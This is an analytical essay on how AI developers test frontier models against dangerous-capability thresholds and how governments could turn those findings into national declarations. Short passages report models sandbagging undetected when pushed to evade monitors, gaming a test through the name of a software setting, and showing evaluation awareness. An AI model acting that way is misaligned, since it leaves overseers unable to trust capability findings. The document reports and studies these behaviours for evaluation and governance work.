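Once two states agree on the wording of a level, someone has to find out whether a system has reached it. Testers can't check the most dangerous levels directly, because no laboratory would let volunteers make and release a plague to measure how much its model helped them. They instead use evaluations, which are structured tests of skills that someone would need to cause such harm. They choose tests that represent the level, draw out the model's best performance, compare the scores with a cut-off, and ask experts what the results mean. Someone at the company then decides whether the system has reached the level.

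### Choosing the tests

The method that takes the least work is to compare a new model with an old one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions than one the developer has already judged safe, testers can usually stop testing, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This method can't show that the strongest model has not crossed the threshold, because there is no stronger model to compare it with. But a declaration covers every AI system in a country, and the comparison could probably support a finding of "not crossed" for most of them.

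For the strongest models, testers can look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that most people lack and would need to cause the harm. If novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model supplies those skills. Testers can also simulate the threat by having novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without. A simulation comes closer to what the threshold describes, but it takes much longer and costs much more.

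Bottleneck tests depend on guesses about where the bottlenecks are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, gives examples. For the High level in biology, OpenAI supposes that novices struggle most with hands-on laboratory work, particularly its unwritten tricks, so its four tests are about troubleshooting experiments. For the Critical level, it supposes that one obstacle is designing new pathogens, and it tests for this with safer stand-ins, such as predicting how mutations change a well-studied human protein or how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve over 30 days. A model could conceivably be poor at these tasks and good at designing pathogens, or the reverse.

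### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during testing. Safety training interferes with this, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores zero on it even if it knows the answer.

One of OpenAI's four tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent cut-off, but it refused or deflected another 16. OpenAI counts those as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, which raises the score to 54, or 90 per cent. Leaving them out would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, also above the cut-off.

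Developers can reduce the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, from which they have removed the safety training. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in June, reports that the helpful-only version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

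Models also do better with more time, tools and money. The forum post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's test of designing RNA sequences for giving the model too few resources. The people who set the human benchmark had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a specialised chip and a million tokens (short chunks of text), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. A government trying to get the most out of a model would almost certainly spend more than $50.

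OpenAI describes its own results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts or longer runs might bring out more.

### Comparing the scores with a cut-off

For three of its four biology tests for High capability, OpenAI sets the cut-off at roughly the 80th percentile of experts who took the same test. For the fourth, which covers unwritten knowledge, it uses the score that experts would get by giving their most common answer to each question.

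| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four cut-offs with the adjustment for refusals, and two without it. OpenAI suspects that the last two tests in the table have become too easy to be informative, and may retire them. It still treated Astra "precautionarily" as High, and added that further laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. Another company with the same results could require a model to pass all four cut-offs before treating it as High.

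The cut-offs for Critical are less well founded. OpenAI based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes the whole approach as preliminary. Astra fell short of all four, three by a wide margin. It came closest on a test of predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would package properly, where it scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600 and would have passed if the experts had suggested 0.5.

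### Asking experts and deciding

Test scores are seldom conclusive, so developers also ask specialists to work on a dangerous scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports ratings from three chemists on a scale of 0 to 4. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, meaning it helped no more than a textbook or a simple web search. An average would match none of the three ratings. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 finding agree with Anthropic's conclusion but object that it relies so heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts.

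Small numbers also limit what the team experiments can show. In June, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI, and had the teams spend 16 hours using Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that Mythos 5 made up for the missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had one.

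Six teams are too few to show much about the effect of expertise. If expertise made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, and if it made a small difference, they would do so only a little less often.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision after subject experts have written up the evidence and colleagues have commented on it.

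### The Astra finding, August to September 2026

OpenAI's decision about Astra's cybersecurity level went through all of these steps in under a month. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High at most. In early August, a few days of internal tests showed that Astra, then unreleased, was much stronger. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's uses as an agent, including in training.

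Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, even at the lowest level of effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination from the training data. In one task, for example, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

The replacement test used 20 serious flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Those two are much better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have learned them from its training data.

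The strongest evidence came from tests led by OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack widely used, well-protected software. They watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

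OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release before announcing on 1 September that the model "meets" the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, with restrictions on the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

In an outside test, the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The Critical level is about hardened targets, so this counts somewhat against OpenAI's finding, though Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" or spent less effort on each target. Astra's failures don't cancel the successes that OpenAI's experts saw, but they leave some doubt about whether it can defeat "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires, since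 the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system.

### One success and many failures

A test in which a model does something dangerous shows that it can, but a failure shows only that the model failed that time, with those instructions and those tools.

Suppose a model can break into a certain system on 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who try 20 times have about a two in three chance of seeing no successes, because 0.98<sup>20</sup> is roughly 0.67. They would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate was below 2 per cent. An attacker who made a thousand attempts could expect about 20 successes. Even 150 failures would be evidence only about the testers' own way of using the model, and somebody else might find a better one.

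Successes can mislead too. Astra's first browser attack worked on a version with some protections missing, and its perfect score may have come partly from memory. On a protein test that OpenAI has now dropped, some early versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test's software to work out how many right answers to expect. Testers can usually check a suspicious success by repeating it under stricter conditions, as OpenAI did with the browser, but no single repeat can check a failure in the same way.

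### Tests that no longer work as intended

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to identify the High level in cybersecurity because they were saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has at least the ability its hardest questions require. But a government that makes a declaration every year would have trouble comparing results from year to year if its developers kept replacing the tests.

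Testers may also be unable to reach a finding when a test is saturated. In simulated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. Anthropic found significant rates of it in Mythos 5. The model didn't always mention it in its written reasoning, so Anthropic also looked for signs in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Awareness alone needn't lower a score, since students know when they are sitting an exam and mostly try their best, but it becomes a serious problem if the model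 has a reason to look weak.

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

### Why "cannot rule out" is so common

In practice, developers reach one of three results: the threshold was crossed, it was not crossed, or the evidence doesn't exclude a crossing. The safety frameworks seem to allow only the first two, and developers use various terms for the third.

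| Date | Model and level | Developer's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, weapons threshold for ASL-3 | Not yet determined | Cannot rule out |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Treated as having the capability | Cannot rule out |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, new chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Does not cross, but near the border | Not crossed |
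| 7 August 2026 | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Cannot rule out | Cannot rule out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Meets the threshold | Crossed |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, second tier of manipulation | Inconclusive | Cannot rule out |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra, High in biology and chemistry | Treated as High as a precaution | Cannot rule out |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra, Critical in biology and chemistry | Need not be treated as Critical | Not crossed |
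| 3 September 2026 | Astra, High in AI self-improvement | Does not reach it | Not crossed |

Only one of these nine findings is a plain "crossed". Five are versions of "cannot rule out".

A company's rules can make the third result routine, as the case of Claude Opus 4 shows. It was the first model that Anthropic released with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. It had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. But Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic could therefore act without resolving the question, and it reserved the right to relax the safeguards if Opus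 4 later turned out to be below the threshold.

This is sensible for a company, because people could die if it says "not crossed" about a dangerous model, whereas saying "cannot rule out" about a harmless one means spending money on safeguards and annoying some customers.

Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to keep investigating whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Mythos 5 system card says Anthropic may go into less detail on that question if it has already put the necessary protections in place. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. A rival state would still not know what the model could do without safeguards.

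OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in 25 days, probably in large part because the doubt concerned cyber capability. Experts can let a model attack a copy of a real browser in a laboratory and see whether the attack works. Biological capability is harder to observe and measure, as SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out, so a "cannot rule out" in biology can last much longer.

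### Whether gaps in the evidence favour "not crossed"

The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the difficulty of testing biases findings towards "not crossed". A company can conclude that a model has reached CB-2 only if it has evidence that the model comes close to making a new weapon possible from start to finish, which nobody can ethically test. It can conclude otherwise just by citing one part of the process that is missing or uncertain. Partial evidence can therefore always seem suggestive but insufficient, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

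A missing capability is quite different from an uncertain one, but the argument treats them alike. If the model clearly can't do a necessary step, and the team using it can't either, the right finding is "not crossed". If nobody has tested the step, the lack of a result isn't evidence for either finding.

Anthropic's case that Mythos 5 has not crossed the threshold rests mainly on two weaknesses that testers saw. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor judgement, sometimes carrying out plans that contained flaws it had itself noticed. Anthropic adds a third reason, which is that it can't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. But this doesn't show a weakness in the model, because an untested design might work well.

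Anthropic also gives less weight to high test scores because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on tidy tests. This is reasonable, but it too makes a finding of "not crossed" more likely.

There was also strong evidence for a finding of "crossed". The graders of the crop disease exercise estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. Anthropic called its judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". All of this is compatible with "not crossed", because the threshold requires the model to replace scarce experts, not just help them.

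The CB-1 finding is the best objection to the post's argument. Anthropic can't test the making of a known weapon from start to finish either, yet it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 in the absence of "compelling evidence to the contrary". The same kind of gap in testing led to opposite findings at the two levels. The finding seems to depend on which side has the burden of proof, and a company can choose that when it writes its rules.

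For CB-1, Anthropic used real-time filters on dangerous requests and defences against theft of the model. For CB-2, it added filters that send advanced biology requests from Fable 5, the public version of the same model, to an older model. The post objects that the CB-2 filters were at Anthropic's discretion, since no rule required them for a model that hadn't crossed the threshold.

The post proposes extra warning levels below the main ones, based on things a laboratory can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often a person has to correct the model. If developers fixed these levels before testing, they would have less room to explain away an awkward result. The proposal is promising but unfinished, because the post doesn't define any of the levels, and people would disagree about where to set each one.

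### What error rates do to a finding

If the evidence is biased towards "not crossed", testers will miss more of the real crossings. The arithmetic here uses invented numbers to show how much that matters.

Suppose a well-informed person thinks, before any tests, that there is a 30 per cent chance a system has crossed the threshold. The tests miss 25 per cent of real crossings and raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of systems that haven't crossed. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 have crossed, and the tests miss 75 of them. The other 700 haven't crossed, and the tests correctly identify 630 of them. So 705 systems get a finding of "not crossed", and 75 of those, about 11 per cent, have crossed.

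Now suppose the tests miss 60 per cent of real crossings, perhaps because of poor elicitation. The testers then wrongly pass 180 systems instead of 75, and those 180 are about 22 per cent of the 810 systems that pass. A finding of "not crossed" therefore lowers the chance of a crossing only from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent.

| | 25% miss rate | 60% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing before the tests | 30% | 30% |
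| Chance after "not crossed" | 11% | 22% |
| Chance after "crossed" | 76% | 63% |

A third result can make the other two more reliable. Suppose that testers may also answer "cannot rule out", and that they sort the same 1,000 systems like this:

| Finding | Had crossed | Had not crossed | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 150 | 20 | 88% |
| Cannot rule out | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Not crossed | 30 | 500 | 6% |

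A finding of "not crossed" is informative because the testers put doubtful systems in a separate group. If they had to put all 300 doubtful systems under "not crossed", the chance that a system in that group had crossed the threshold would triple to 18 per cent. If they put them under "crossed" instead, the "not crossed" group would stay as reliable as before, but 43 per cent of the systems under "crossed" would not have crossed the threshold.

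Nobody knows the miss rate for tests like these. To measure it, testers would need systems whose true status they already knew. They could make some by training models to hide an ability, then count how often colleagues who didn't know about it found it. But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to find than one that nobody suspects.

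## How company findings become a national statement

Private companies own most of the systems a declaration would cover, so a government needs their findings before it can declare anything. Developers already send governments a good deal of information, mostly test results, risk assessments and incident reports. To sign something like the specimen declaration, State A would also need to know whether each system has crossed the threshold.

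### What reaches each government

The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Government | Can it require an answer? | What it receives | Does threshold status reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, though its detailed code is voluntary | Tiers, forecasts, full evaluation results | Largely, on each company's own tiers |
| California | Yes | Public summaries at release, confidential ones on internal use | Usually for released models, not necessarily for internal ones |
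| United States | No | Early access to models | Yes, for cyber capability, if the developer volunteers |
| United Kingdom | No | Results of its own tests | Only if officials draw a finding from those tests |
| China | Yes, for services to the public | Security assessments and algorithm filings | Apparently not |

The EU comes closest to collecting the information a declaration needs. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Developers can meet these duties by following the code of practice, and the details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that follows the code defines tiers of capability for the main risks and sends its framework, unredacted, to the AI Office,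 the Commission body that supervises these models. The framework must include an estimate of when the developer will have a model beyond the highest tier that "any of their existing models" has reached. The AI Office needs to know that tier to understand the estimate, so the forecast more or less reveals the company's current status.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer also sends a Model Report with all the relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Officials with enough expertise could use it to check the company's finding. But a model that never goes on the market may never get a report, and a developer can redact whatever its own country's national security laws require. The US government could therefore stop an American company from telling the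 EU about a sensitive capability. The AI Office's powers are also new, applying to new models from August 2026 and to older ones a year later, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The three models that the code's drafters name as examples all come from American companies. The EU may therefore learn a good deal about the status of American systems, but it has to keep that information confidential.

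California's government has more power to demand information than the US federal government does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish their thresholds and, whenever they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The threshold status of released models is therefore often public. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

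But that summary is about risk, so a company could honestly report that a closely guarded model past the threshold poses a low risk, and California might never learn that the model had crossed it. California also doesn't conduct foreign policy. The law lets state officials pass incident reports and employee reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. Another clause limits access to people with a specific need to know. A federal official drafting a declaration might qualify, but the text leaves that open.

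President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the government, but not to report that a particular capability had emerged (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Its replacement, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), is voluntary for developers. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

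This is a threshold finding that the government makes itself, even for unreleased models, which is almost exactly what a declaration requires. But it covers only one domain and only the developers who take part, and hardly anyone outside the government knows how it works. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents under freedom of information law, but in November the administration declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration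 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In June the administration had also reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates leading models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

It is reasonable to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on it. But if a secret benchmark defined "covered frontier model" and Washington told Beijing that no American system was one, Beijing would not know what that meant, and Washington could change the threshold without anyone noticing. The US government could probably describe the threshold in words and keep the test questions classified.

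Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the EU code's drafting group note. It depends on developers for access, which lets it reach its own view of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. But Mythos 5 is an American model, and a British developer could refuse the Institute access without breaking any rule the Institute enforces.

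China's filing rules are compulsory, but they focus on what chatbots tell the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could shape opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't apply to systems that developers don't offer to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposed in 2025 that developers warn regulators about models nearing a dangerous threshold, which suggests that the filings didn't already do this. Beijing could also ask a Chinese company about its models directly, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

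Each of these governments could fill the gap without a large new bureaucracy. It could send every major developer the agreed wording of Level 3 and require a signed answer on whether any system the developer has trained or runs has reached that level. The answers would at least all use the same definition, which the company frameworks do not.

### The highest status counts

The government then has to combine the company findings into one national status. Under the specimen's wording, this is the highest status of any covered system. One system past the level makes the country "crossed", however many others fall short. If none has crossed but the evidence on one is unclear, the national status should be "cannot rule out". An average would be useless because harmless systems don't reduce the danger from a dangerous one.

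Under this rule, a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of systems grows. Suppose a country has ten systems, all below the level, and the tests have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting each one as "crossed". The chance that all ten get the right result is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, so there is a 40 per cent chance that the country declares a crossing that hasn't happened. With twenty systems, it would be 64 per cent.

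These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If every developer used the same flawed test, the false alarms would tend to occur together, and the national rate would fall towards 5 per cent. A government could also order a second, independent test of any system that tested positive. That would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25 per cent per system and about 2.5 per cent across all ten, but more crossings would be missed. If each test misses 25 per cent of crossings, requiring two positive results means missing 44 per cent.

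The chance of at least one doubtful result also grows with the number of systems tested. In the earlier invented figures for a three-way finding, testers cleared 500 of the 700 systems that hadn't crossed the threshold. At that rate, they would clear all of a group of ten such systems only about 3 per cent of the time. Quick comparisons should clear most of the weaker systems, but a country with several developers near the threshold should expect to declare "cannot rule out" in most years.

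A wrong "not crossed" declaration usually happens because nobody assessed a system that had crossed. By comparison, if a government tests two systems that have crossed, and each test independently has a 25 per cent chance of missing, the tests will miss both about 6 per cent of the time.

Suppose State A has two strong systems, each with a 30 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold, and tests only one. The test has the same 25 per cent miss rate and 10 per cent false-alarm rate as in the earlier example, and the result is "not crossed".

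| What State A does | Chance that at least one system has crossed |
|---|---|
| Tests one system, which passes | 37% |
| Halves the miss rate, tests one system, which passes | 34% |
| Tests both systems with the original tests, and both pass | 20% |

Better tests barely help here, because most of the danger comes from the system State A hasn't tested. A government with a limited budget should probably spend it first on finding out which systems exist.

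### Which systems the declaration covers

The specimen covers every system that anyone under State A's jurisdiction "has trained or operates, whether released or not". Some real cases do not clearly fit this wording.

Anthropic's Model 2 is the best-known unreleased system. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff use it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It hasn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes, presumably because no release is planned. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it was probably the best model in the world at the time. So what may have been the strongest model in the world had been tested less fully than the weaker one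 on sale.

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, the lead is about 1.5 points, which thezvi reckons is a month of normal progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. The second gap matters more for a threshold about automated research. Anthropic judged that its models hadn't reached that threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

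A declaration limited to released models would have left Model 2 out. Covering every trained model would also be a problem because there are so many. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it never means to release. State A could reasonably ask for a full assessment of any model that employees use in their work or that beats the strongest model already assessed, and accept a quick comparison for the rest.

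A government can order its military and intelligence agencies to report on their AI systems but may not want to share their answers with anyone else. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that states may refuse to let others track the chips in sensitive military data centres or inspect classified research programmes. Developers' findings won't supply the missing information, because an intelligence agency might take a commercial model that fell short of Level 3 and train it further on secret material until it crossed that level. The developer's finding of "not crossed" would still be correct for the version it sold.

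A status declaration can include secret systems more easily than a count can, because State A never has to say which system crossed the threshold. This protects a secret system only while a commercial system could plausibly have crossed it. If all the known commercial models are well below the threshold, declaring that it has been crossed reveals a secret programme. A government that can't accept this should limit its declaration to civilian systems and say so in the text. The declaration would be weaker, but State B would know what it left out.

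Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, create a different problem. If one passed Level 3, under the specimen's wording every country where somebody ran it would have crossed, even those with no AI industry. That status would be more or less permanent. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and argues that nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. From then on, State B would learn nothing about State A's own progress from a yearly declaration of "crossed". The simplest remedy is to list such models in an annex and exclude them, while still covering any version that somebody in State A has improved.

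When a company trains a model in one country and runs it in another, both governments should declare it. If only the country where the model was trained declared it, a company could avoid the declaration by training abroad and importing the weights. The developer's own stored copy would go undeclared if only the country where the model runs reported it. Double reporting does no harm, because nobody adds the statuses together as they would missile counts.

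Getting the information is harder. The government that hosts a data centre may know only that a foreign customer has rented it. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), even the European Commission needed an agreement with Anthropic to gain access to Mythos. The Commission confirmed the agreement on 1 June 2026, after the model had launched in April.

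A model can also cross the threshold after its release, without any change to its weights, if someone connects it to better tools or lets it run for longer. Under the EU's code, extra tools, further training and more computing power at the time of use are grounds for updating the Model Report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update before putting the change on the market. But customers also build tools, and the developer may hear about them late or not at all. In California, each developer's own framework determines how much a model has to change before the developer must publish a new assessment.

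With these cases in mind, State A might replace the specimen's coverage sentence with something longer:

> This declaration covers every AI system that any person, company or public agency under State A's jurisdiction has trained, stores or operates, including systems used internally and those of the armed forces and intelligence services. State A has judged each system with the best tools known to it on the date above. The declaration excludes the publicly downloadable models listed in Annex 1 but covers every modified version of them.

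No government could assess everything this describes, so it would need a way to choose which systems to look at. Training compute is useful for this, though it is a poor measure of capability. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. The chairs of the EU drafting group complain that the European line, which they expected to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, may soon catch hundreds of models. A higher line would save work but let through smaller models that have caught up. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach Level 3 this year, it might take between 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year. Within months, a fixed line would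 miss new models that reached the same level with less compute, so the states would have to lower it regularly and accept the extra work.

### How long a declaration stays true

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covers events up to 15 July, so its newest information was already 30 days old when it came out. thezvi remarks that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems like "quite a while". Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so the newest information in each one is four to seven months old by the time the next is due.

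A declaration based on such reports would have the same delay. OpenAI's finding on Astra changed from "cannot rule out" to "crossed" in 25 days. If the United States had made an annual declaration on 1 July 2026 that no system had reached Critical in cybersecurity, that declaration would have stayed on the record for ten months after OpenAI announced that one had.

A "not crossed" declaration becomes outdated sooner when the field is moving faster. The table assumes that the declaration was certainly right on its date and that the chance of a first crossing is the same every month.

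| Age of the declaration | 2% chance of a crossing each month | 5% chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% chance it is now wrong | 14% |
| 6 months | 11% | 26% |
| 12 months | 22% | 46% |

At the faster rate, a year-old declaration is only slightly more likely than not to still be correct. Nobody knows the true monthly rate, but it surely rises as models approach a level, so a government whose models are near a level should declare more often than one whose models are far below it.

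A state can make declarations on a fixed schedule or in response to specific events. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends using both. In a proposal for a hypothetical US government AI project, technical teams would report to their leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount or a model showed one of a list of named capabilities. Company frameworks of the time set the compute trigger at a twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. The same triggers could prompt State A to check its status, though it needn't issue a new declaration if nothing had changed.

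If State A reported only when an event required it, State B could hear nothing for eight months and not know whether State A's systems were still below the threshold or somebody had failed to report a crossing. Regular declarations solve this if each one expires. State A might write that its finding lapses after 90 days, and that it will notify State B within five days if it can no longer stand by the finding. After day 90, silence would mean only that there was no current declaration.

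The state should give notice when a company cannot rule out that its system has crossed the threshold, rather than when the company concludes that it has. In Astra's case, that would have given a foreign government more than three weeks' warning of the final result.

State A would also need a way to correct old declarations. The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The original rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, because its earlier report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models.

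A fast company finding is of little use if a ministry then delays it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A declaration needs lawyers and diplomats as well as fast transmission, so it may take longer than a few hours. But if officials had taken three weeks to clear a declaration of "cannot rule out" about Astra, it would have been out of date four days after they sent it.

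## What a yes-or-no statement tells another state

Suppose State A's officials clear their declaration in a day, and State B's foreign ministry reads that no covered system has reached Level 3. Even if State B believes this, it has learned only one fact about State A's AI. There is a serious case for saying so little, though an official used to missile counts might want more. A coarse statement gives a rival little to exploit, and a government can act on it quickly. In some circumstances, a sceptical reader can also believe a coarse statement when an exact figure would be worthless.

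### What the declaration keeps back

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms agreements are rare because of what inspectors learn. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons programme to deter cheating. But inspectors who look for hidden missiles also see how well the base is defended. If they see too much, their government may gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit the weak points, than by keeping the agreement.

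In Coe and Vaynman's model, both limits apply to the chance that monitoring detects cheating. Suppose State B needs a 70 per cent chance before it will trust an agreement, but any inspection that gives it more than a 50 per cent chance would also show State B where to strike. Then no inspection scheme works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful arms control agreement covered only large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

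Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off gets worse when a capability is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian technology, or housed with other secrets. All of this applies to an advanced AI system. An inspector who could confirm that nothing in State A's best laboratory was past Level 3 would probably also learn how the laboratory trains and guards its models, which is most of what a thief would want to know.

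A status declaration avoids nearly all of this, because State B gets only a yes or no for each domain. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a dilemma in which states want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian uses. A declaration avoids this dilemma too, because it restrains nothing, and State A's hospitals and software companies can carry on as before.

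A yes-or-no statement still leaks some information. Coe and Vaynman note that even voluntary reports may let a reader infer things the writer didn't mean to disclose. For example, if State A declares a crossing in biology two months after a new government data centre opens, State B can guess what the data centre is for.

The other difficulty is that a declaration reveals very little, which is also why it is safe to make. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically advanced state to zero nuclear weapons takes closer monitoring than limiting it to a hundred, since a few hidden weapons change the balance more when the other side expects none. "Not crossed" is likewise a declaration of zero, so State B would need unusually good evidence from other sources before relying on it to cut its own defences.

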